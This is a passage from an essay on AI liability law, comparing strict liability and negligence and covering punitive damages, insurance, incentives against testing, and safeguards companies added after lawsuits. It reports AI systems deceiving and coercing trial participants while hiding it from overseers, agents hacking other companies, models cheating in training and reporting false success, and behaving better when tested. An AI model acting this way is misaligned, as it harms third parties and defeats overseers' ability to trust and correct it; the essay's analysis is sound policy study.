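Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the disaster no matter how careful it was, but it can lose only its $5 billion, while society bears the full $200 billion loss. The basic programme therefore has an expected cost to the developer of $10 million plus 1% of $5 billion, or $60 million.

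| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company picks the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. It would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose.

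Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a careful company can escape liability. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing even if the disaster happens. That is less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic programme, so the company chooses the advanced one and halves the remaining risk.

But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200 million, while the basic programme still costs the company only $60 million. The company therefore goes back to the basic one, and the stricter standard leaves the public less safe. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but with these numbers that is true only of the advanced one.

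Even that gain depends on predictable courts. If the company is sure to lose in court with the basic programme, the advanced one is cheaper only if it cuts the chance of losing to below 40%.

The case for negligence is stronger when a precaution makes a disaster smaller instead of less likely. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Its lawyers could also tell executives that good testing offers some protection against bankruptcy, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

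Neither rule fully solves the problem of a company that already faces a ruinous claim. Such a company has little left to lose, so it might rush out a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that developers should pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

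Weil uses a car accident to illustrate how narrow negligence is. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Economists distinguish between a person's level of care (how safely she drives) and her level of activity (how much she drives), and negligence law mostly regulates care. By analogy, a developer could run every standard test, release a model that is still dangerous and owe nothing. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would have a reason to delay the release or invent new precautions. Jurors would also not have to decide what careful AI engineering looks like.

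Besides citing the drug-company precedent described in the previous section, Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can count as carelessness in the business of releasing models just as easily as it can count as too much activity. Courts don't question a driver's choice of route because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but society has no similar norm accepting the release of a system that might encourage a child to kill himself. Jury instructions don't mention that distinction, which economists draw, and a developer that told jurors it had released a model it couldn't make safe would invite extra damages.

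That argument is persuasive when the developer knew, or should have known, that a serious danger remained, but less so when the developer ran all the usual tests and found nothing, since jurors would have little reason to call the release careless. Strict liability would make that developer pay damages too, which gives it more reason to look further.

### Useful products under strict liability

Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns benefits that developers create but can't charge for. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines earns its developer $20 million a year, gives the public another $200 million in benefits, and causes $50 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million a year and withdraw the chatbot, and society would lose $170 million a year in net benefits. Under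 negligence, the developer would keep offering the chatbot because it wouldn't be liable for harm that reasonable precautions couldn't prevent.

Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market. Most effects on AI would be less drastic. A developer might train its model to refuse questions about safe doses, or sell to businesses rather than consumers, some of whom have mental illnesses.

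Strict liability works better than negligence if the benefits are smaller. If the public gained only $10 million from the chatbot, its harm would exceed its total benefits by $20 million. Strict liability would rightly remove it from the market, while negligence might not.

Weil responds that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. A subsidy of just over $30 million would keep the first chatbot on the market. But officials would have to know which products deserved subsidies, and Weil doubts that they understand the technology well enough to write good safety rules.

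Narrower forms of strict liability avoid some of these objections. Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. That would exempt the medical chatbot, but catastrophes are the harms companies are least able to pay for.

Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for the egregious malfunctions described in the previous section. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that a rule for malfunctions could become a "perfection tax". A content filter is meant to stop harmful content, so every harmful response that gets through counts as a malfunction, however well designed the filter is. A developer could then face strict liability because it had added a safeguard.

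### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that strict liability alone can't deter harm too large for anyone to pay for, and proposes punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish and deter. Courts would award them after near misses, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, for an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

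Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm the company could expect to cause. Their ratio is 1 to 100 in the example. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average *E*ₚ across all the compensable injuries. The participants' injuries are alike, so *E*ₚ/*E*ₐ is 1 and each participant's share is $20 million.

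That ratio is meant to address the risk that a company could prevent embarrassing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train the system not to deceive trial participants but leave it prone to deceiving everyone else. Weil accepts that this danger is real and wants courts to weigh the ratio heavily.

The example also understates the necessary award. A $2 billion award makes the company bear the full risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and lead to a successful lawsuit. If the chance of that is 10%, the award has to be $20 billion, which could bankrupt the company. Weil recognises that the harm punitive damages can cover is limited by how common near misses are. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they can cover only ten times that loss. Weil (2024) adds in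 *The limits of liability* that the method fails for dangers unlikely to produce any warning. A system that behaved well until it could do great damage would be one such danger.

Current law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no court has based them on a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules, but a statute can't remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation.

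Jurors would also have to estimate tiny probabilities. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely that is. Unlike a regulator approving the system in advance, the jury would at least know how it had failed. But much of this evidence would come from the developer's own tests, which gives the developer a new reason not to run them. Weil reduces that temptation by basing the estimate on what the company should have known as well as what it did know.

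### Insurance

Insurance can put more money at stake than the developer has. Suppose the law made the $5 billion developer buy $35 billion of cover for losses beyond its own assets. If the insurer charged exactly its expected losses, the premium would be $350 million with the basic safety programme, $175 million with the advanced one and $35 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the developer's own expected costs gives totals of $410 million, $250 million and $240 million, so the developer would choose the comprehensive programme.

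If the insurer couldn't tell the programmes apart, it would charge the same premium for all three, and the basic programme would again be the cheapest, as it was without insurance.

Weil (2026) proposes compulsory insurance of this kind in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the developer closely and demand improvements. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

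Insurers are pulling back from covering AI. A think-tank report, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), says that more than 60 insurers filed this year to exclude AI from policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could end a customer's cover. Some insurers want the option to exclude AI but don't plan to use it yet. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

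These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but developers can't buy enough cover either. CSIS cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, less than 1% of the $35 billion in the example. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside, but unless it passes the risk on to other insurers, no outsider has a stake in whether the developer is careful.

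In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about whether AI losses can be insured will prove exaggerated. Many existing policies cover these losses without mentioning them. Sharkey and Abraham also expect specialised AI insurance to grow the way cyber insurance did when it grew into a $16.5 billion American business.

But the cyber insurance market may have grown without making computers much safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, explain that insurers relied on questionnaires and rarely inspected customers' systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security seldom earned a discount, as with the flat premium in the example. Insurers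 also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 and had to raise prices sharply.

The two accounts are compatible, because Sharkey and Abraham's figure measures sales rather than safety. Weil would have insurers base AI premiums on a model's training compute, its evaluation results and how widely the developer deploys it, and charge more when a system is hard to assess. Few companies build the most capable models, so an insurer could study each company far more closely than it studies each of its thousands of ordinary business customers. Competition could still push insurers to inspect lightly, as it did in the cyber insurance market.

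Even a good insurer has no financial reason to price in a catastrophe that would bankrupt both it and the developer. For losses that large, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear operators already share liability in a similar way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

### How a test result raises the bill

A bad test result can increase the damages as well as a company's chance of losing a lawsuit. Courts award punitive damages for reckless indifference, which includes consciously ignoring a known and substantial risk. A test report can show that the company knew about the risk.

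In the opening section's chatbot example, where damages were $50 million, running an evaluation but fixing only part of what it found raised expected liability from $2 million to $2.4 million. Now suppose the test report gives a winning plaintiff a 25% chance of receiving another $100 million in punitive damages. The average award rises to $75 million and expected liability to $3.6 million.

Strict liability would not remove this problem. A plaintiff would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability could make ignorance more valuable, because causation would be one of the few things left for the plaintiff to prove. A study showing that a product can cause a certain kind of injury would then hurt the company more than it does under negligence.

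### Open releases and missing logs

A developer's choice of how to release a model can also make causation harder to prove. The developer can log what customers do with a model on its own servers. But if an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a closed release has a 1% chance of enabling a $500 million attack, and that logs give the victims a 60% chance of proving that the release enabled it. An open release has a 2% chance of enabling the attack, but the victims have only a 10% chance of proving it. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $3 million for the closed release and $1 million for the open one, even though the open one is twice as likely to enable the attack.

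Negligence can reverse this. If jurors were 20% likely to find the closed release careless and 90% likely to find the open one careless, the expected payments would be $600,000 for the closed release and $900,000 for the open one. With these odds of proving causation, the closed release is cheaper only if jurors are more than three times as likely to find the open one careless.

Ramakrishnan argues that the law creates this incentive, but does not claim that it is why any company has published its weights. Open models also help independent safety researchers and people defending computer networks. A developer with a closed model could gain some of the same legal advantage by keeping few logs, and privacy law gives it a respectable reason to do so.

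Courts have sometimes helped victims who can't identify the product that injured them. Ramakrishnan cites *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer but couldn't show which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. This approach would be harder to apply to open-weight models because they differ in what they can do, whereas DES was the same drug whoever made it. An attacker might also have used a closed model or none at all.

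### Toxic substances and cybersecurity

The incentive to avoid knowledge is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan cites Margaret Berger, who explained in 1997 why a company could rationally decide that testing its products and disclosing the results was against its interests. Wendy Wagner argued that year that the causation rules rewarded ignorance, since a victim who can't show that a substance causes her illness usually loses. These are mainly arguments about incentives, so they don't establish how many tests companies skipped.

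Cybersecurity provides more direct evidence of what companies do. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations after a cyberattack. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs might use the information. As a result, insurers often can't learn from their own claims which safeguards work.

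Companies also kept most attacks secret unless the law required them to disclose them. In 2002, California passed the first American law on reporting breaches of personal data, and early cyber insurance mostly covered those breaches, partly because insurers had some data on them. The comparison with AI testing is imperfect because these records described past attacks. A developer deciding whether to test an unreleased model can still prevent the harm, which makes what it learns from testing more valuable.

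### Rewarding and requiring tests

Test results can protect a company too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that openness and thorough documentation reduce liability for responsible developers. OpenAI's defence in the *Raine* case relies on its testing. In the chatbot example, acting on all the evaluation's findings cut expected liability from $2 million to $600,000.

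How much documentation helps a company's defence depends on whether the company can fix the problems it finds. Engineers can often block a dangerous answer they have found, but they may not know how to remove a model's general tendency to deceive. A company that finds such a tendency may have to choose between withholding the model and releasing it with records showing that the company knew about the problem. Documenting routine tests therefore helps a company's defence more than documenting research into poorly understood dangers.

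Courts can already treat a failure to run standard tests as carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures also make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay additional damages if it didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or didn't hire competent independent investigators. In the chatbot example, an additional $40 million in damages would make skipping the evaluation as expensive as running it and fixing only part of the problem.

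These penalties would apply only if a victim sued and won, so they would do little about harms that nobody traces to the developer. They also would not deter a company that is already bankrupt. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests making directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had no independent investigators. Executives usually have insurance against personal liability, but CSIS reports that insurers are seeking to exclude AI from those policies as well.

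Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough and wants the law to require testing in advance. Federal agencies can already order tests of chemicals, and when every developer must run the same test, no company gains by staying ignorant of the risks. California's SB 53 moves in this direction with its rules on published frameworks and incident reports, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the law caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

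A developer could also comply with a testing requirement by choosing tests that are unlikely to find problems. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil objects that developers would tend to choose lenient auditors, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Letting an insurer or a regulator choose the auditor would reduce that problem.

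Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from disclosing incidents. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report mistakes confidentially. Confidentiality would encourage developers to be candid but could deprive victims of evidence. A legislature could keep the reports confidential while letting plaintiffs obtain the underlying logs and test results. Developers would then risk less by reporting an incident, but they would still have a reason to keep fewer logs.

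## What companies changed after they were sued

If liability shapes what companies build, a company that is sued should add safeguards that reduce its liability under the doctrine used against it. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI have mostly done so. Rights holders won controls on copyrighted output, and after families sued over teenagers' deaths, companies introduced age limits and better responses to users in distress. But the lawsuits didn't necessarily cause these changes, because journalists, legislators and regulators often demanded the same ones in the same weeks.

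### Song lyrics and Sora characters

Music publishers, including Universal, sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its Claude models reproduced song lyrics. The two sides resolved part of the dispute on 30 December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024). Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic must keep its guardrails against infringing lyrics and build them into future models. The one new element, according to Fortune (2025), is a procedure for publishers to tell Anthropic when the guardrails fail. The court can settle any disagreement over how the company applies them.

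Anthropic said the agreement was consistent with its existing efforts to prevent infringement. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the guardrails were already in place when the company signed. The lawsuit was 14 months old by then, so it may still have influenced them. The agreement made the guardrails compulsory, so Anthropic can't quietly drop them from a new model. It did not cover the publishers' request to keep lyrics out of training data. Neither side appears to have published figures on how often Claude reproduced lyrics before and after the agreement.

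Some companies redesign a product as part of a settlement. When Universal settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025, the companies announced a licensed service that would keep users' songs on Udio's platform and use filtering and audio fingerprinting.

OpenAI changed its video app, Sora 2, within days of releasing it on 30 September 2025, apparently before anyone had sued over it. The app initially let users generate well-known characters unless the owners opted out. Studios and talent agencies warned clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to many copyright suits. On 3 October, Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, citing feedback from them and from users.

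Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025) reports that OpenAI also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. OpenAI may therefore have wanted to work with the studios as much as it feared being sued by them. These motives are hard to separate, since a studio can charge for a licence largely because it could sue over unlicensed use.

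### ChatGPT after the *Raine* lawsuit

The Raine family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The same day, the company published a post admitting that ChatGPT had sometimes failed in sensitive conversations and saying it was strengthening safeguards in long ones. On 29 September it released parental controls, which let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates from an account's activity whether the user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings.

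OpenAI also changed the model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the main update to 3 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the new version with the GPT-5 model of 15 August, eleven days before the suit, and reports clinicians' comparisons with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject of conversation | Change in poor responses in real use since 15 August | Hard test conversations handled as intended, before and after | Change in poor responses since GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them |
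|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | −65% | 27% → 92% | −39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | 77% → 91% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About −80% | 50% → 97% | −42% |

The model evidently improved, but OpenAI defined a good response and designed the tests, and the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the company reported from its own measures. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further cut of 65% would leave about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found only 39% fewer. These figures come from different samples of conversations, so they needn't match, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the largest numbers. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and none of these figures measure whether fewer users came to harm.

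OpenAI had started some of this work before the Raines sued. GPT-5's original system card, from early August, mentioned better benchmarks for emotional distress, and in April OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the October update over several months. OpenAI probably did not begin and finish such a project in the 38 days after the complaint, though the lawsuit may well have made it a higher priority.

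OpenAI has continued to add safeguards during the litigation. In the same post that discussed the coordinated California cases, it described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It has also given ChatGPT short safety summaries that help it recognise dangers that become clear only over time. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. If it does, a safeguard for the harms in these lawsuits could also help prevent much larger ones. A complaint that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, over the death of a 15-year-old, still calls ChatGPT's safeguards insufficient.

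### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI announced its first limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company can't have designed them that day, so either it was already working on them or it knew the suit was coming.

Character.AI made a much bigger change a year later. On 29 October 2025 it said that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Until then it would limit these chats to two hours a day. It also said it would introduce a system for checking ages. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company attributed the decision at least partly to questions from regulators.

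Character.AI had several other reasons. A judge had refused to dismiss *Garcia* in May, the FTC had begun its study of companion chatbots in September, and California's governor had signed SB 243 on 13 October. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Character.AI had also started running advertisements in its app in mid-2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Few advertisers want to appear beside a product that parents blame for a child's death.

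The ban may not have lost Character.AI many users. By March 2025, users who gave an age under 18 had created only about a tenth of its US accounts, though the states believe many other minors registered as adults. The company does not appear to have published figures on how many teenagers still get past the ban.

According to Fortune (2026), the court filings on the January 2026 settlement of *Garcia* and the related cases gave no details and contained no admission of liability. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, quotes a joint statement by the company and the families' lawyers that praised the company's recent safety measures. The statement does not say that the settlement requires any of these measures.

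Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. A coalition of attorneys general told the court that the ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a buyer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general had failed to reach binding terms with the company before the bankruptcy. They now wanted any buyer to restrict minors' chats, verify ages by more than a self-declared birthdate and remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors.

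The company's draft sale contract omitted all nine of the states' conditions, Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale in November, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The winning bidder will not receive the accounts of users under 18 and has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That promise is much weaker than Anthropic's agreement on lyrics, which a judge can enforce. The bankruptcy court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still attach conditions.

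Character.AI said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that its business was unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

### Limits on Grok's image editing

Nolan (2026) reports that in early January 2026, people were using xAI's Grok to make thousands of non-consensual sexualised images of real people every hour. On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not change what it would generate for them.

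California announced its investigation on 14 January. Later that day, xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, even for paying users. PBS reports that the company also promised to block such content in places where it was illegal. xAI had at first answered journalists' questions only with "legacy media lies", and Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok.

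xAI presumably had the new blocks under way before California's announcement, so the investigation can't be the whole explanation. The state was evidently not satisfied, because it sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later. xAI does not appear to have published figures on how well the blocks worked.

### Separating lawsuits from other pressures

xAI's location-based limits are the best evidence in these episodes that law affects companies' behavior separately from bad publicity. Grok's bad publicity was worldwide, yet xAI tied part of its response to what each country's law prohibited. A company concerned only with its reputation would have had little reason to do that. These laws made certain images illegal, though, and a company may respond more readily to a clear prohibition than to the risk of losing a negligence case.

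Character.AI did the opposite and also applied its ban in Australia, according to the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Australian courts would not usually be bound by an American jury's view of reasonable care. But a single policy is simpler to run, and Australia was preparing its own rules on companion chatbots. The ban's reach is therefore weak evidence of how much the American lawsuits mattered.

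In October 2025 Meta faced the same FTC study as its rival Character.AI, but not a similar wave of family lawsuits over its chatbots. It announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters and see which topics their children discussed with AI. Meta therefore acted without such lawsuits, but did less than Character.AI. Perhaps regulators and the press pushed the whole industry, and the lawsuits pushed Character.AI further. Differences between the two products could also explain the gap, and two companies are too few to tell.

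A better test would run the same conversations through dated versions of several companies' models. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. The estimated effect of the *Raine* suit would be

(OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (rivals after − rivals before)

Suppose OpenAI's rate of poor responses fell from 30% to 10%, while its rivals' fell from 30% to 18%. Twelve percentage points of OpenAI's drop would be attributed to pressures on the whole industry, and the other 8 to the suit.

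Even this comparison would miss part of liability's effect. Rivals could read the *Raine* complaint too, and some may have improved their chatbots to avoid being sued. The comparison would treat those improvements as if liability had not caused them.

Comparing different harms at one company would help with this problem. If liability drives spending, a developer should have improved its safeguards more against suicide, where courts can award damages, than against agents that defraud strangers, where they usually can't. But suicides also attract more press coverage than fraud, which could explain the same result. Researchers would need to study a harm that gets little publicity but is easy to sue over, or the reverse.

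### Medical implants, CT scanners and small aircraft

Economists have found better natural experiments in other industries. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, a small company that made jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants further alarmed suppliers, and DuPont and other large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

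Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after this surge in suppliers' legal risk. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices. They found no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting of polymers.

This is strong evidence that companies respond to liability, but the suppliers responded by leaving the market rather than by making implants safer. Sales to implant makers were tiny compared with what DuPont stood to lose. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large developer that supplies a model to small companion apps, a role similar to Google's alleged role in *Garcia*. Such a developer might stop serving those apps, but OpenAI could not give up ChatGPT as easily.

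Another study by the same economists suggests that liability can get too much credit for making products safer. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients about eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans, and similar accidents elsewhere received wide coverage. Galasso and Luo found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) that makers of radiation diagnostic devices then developed more technology to reduce the danger, compared with makers of other devices. They attribute this to greater awareness of the risk among patients and hospitals. Bad publicity can therefore make products safer by changing what customers want, which could also explain much of what OpenAI and Character.AI did.

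The effect of liability also depends on its size. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Average liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but very high costs reduced it. Research spending and patents are imperfect measures of safety, since a company can patent a more dangerous product. AI companies can change a model in weeks, without retooling a factory, so they might respond faster than these manufacturers did.

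More liability does not always mean fewer accidents. A 1994 federal law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue. This result probably doesn't apply to the chatbot cases, because a person losing touch with reality can't be expected to make up for a chatbot's bad design by taking more care.

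### Lawsuits without safeguards, and safeguards without lawsuits

Some lawsuits have brought little visible change. Authors have been suing developers over training data since 2023, but the developers have mostly kept training on copyrighted text while defending the practice in court. Google had faced such claims for about two years when Ahmed and colleagues ran their extraction tests, yet the researchers extracted far more of a book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both companies were defendants in copyright cases, so the threat of liability alone can't explain the difference.

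Liability explains hazard evaluations even less well. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. No victim of an AI-assisted weapon or a rogue agent had sued either company. Alignment research was under way even earlier. In December 2022, months before it released Claude, Anthropic described a method for training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles.

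Companies built some safeguards before anyone had sued them. The more plausible causes are that founders and many staff worried about catastrophes, governments were asking for commitments, and customers wanted models that followed instructions. The companies may also have been preparing for future lawsuits, but if every safeguard counts as a response to possible liability, no evidence could count against the idea that liability drives safeguards. The record better supports the more modest claim that lawsuits speed up visible fixes for harms that plaintiffs have already alleged, and sometimes make those fixes binding. Safeguards against other harms depend much more on what a company's leaders choose to fund, and later leaders can cut them.

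## Which harms from misaligned systems each doctrine reaches or misses

If lawsuits mainly produce fixes for harms that plaintiffs have already alleged, it matters which harms they can't allege. The argument's second premise is that existing doctrines miss important harms from misaligned systems. This became harder to defend in autumn 2026, when a nonprofit and the state of California each sued OpenAI over agents that had hacked other organisations. But neither plaintiff was hacked, and courts are far better equipped to stop a particular kind of bad behaviour than to change the model that produced it.

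### Blocking an output or removing a disposition

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as cheating when it can't finish a task honestly. Developers create dispositions through training, often without meaning to. They can try to remove an unwanted one by retraining the model, or leave it in place and use filters to block the resulting outputs, including an agent's actions.

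The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of what a model attempts, as distinct from how safe the product is. The institute, a UK government body, gave OpenAI's model simulated hacking exercises and turned off the filters that normally block unauthorised attacks. The model carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The same exercises with the filters on would have measured the product's safety instead.

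A product can cause harm less often even as its underlying model attempts harm more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old model attempts something harmful in 2% of tasks and a filter stops 90% of the attempts, so 0.2% of tasks end in harm. Its successor attempts harm in 6% of tasks, three times as often, but a better filter stops 98% of the attempts, so only 0.12% of tasks end in harm, a 40% reduction.

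That tendency matters wherever the filter is missing. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company while OpenAI was running them without the filters meant to block high-risk hacking. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states complained about the missing filters in a joint letter.

A filter is enough to prevent some harms. A songwriter who objects only to users seeing her lyrics is not harmed if a filter always blocks them, even if the model could produce them. Deception is harder to filter because the software has to recognise each new lie. A model that learns one kind of bad behaviour may also develop others. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

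The plaintiff has to link her injury to something the system said or did, so a court usually sees only the output from a particular conversation or log. Damages compensate her for that event, and the developer can pay them without retraining the model. An injunction could go further, but a judge has to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do. An order to block particular lyrics is easy to write and check, but an order to remove a model's tendency to deceive is hard to write and check because researchers have no agreed test for whether a developer has succeeded.

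One exception is a claim that sycophancy is a design defect. This claim targets a model's disposition, and the plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal test results that measure it. But the plaintiff can sue only after the disposition has hurt someone.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how each doctrine would probably treat four kinds of misbehaviour, and the element on which the claim depends.

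| Doctrine | An internal agent hacks another company | An agent cheats and reports success | A model behaves better when it detects a test | A near miss injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
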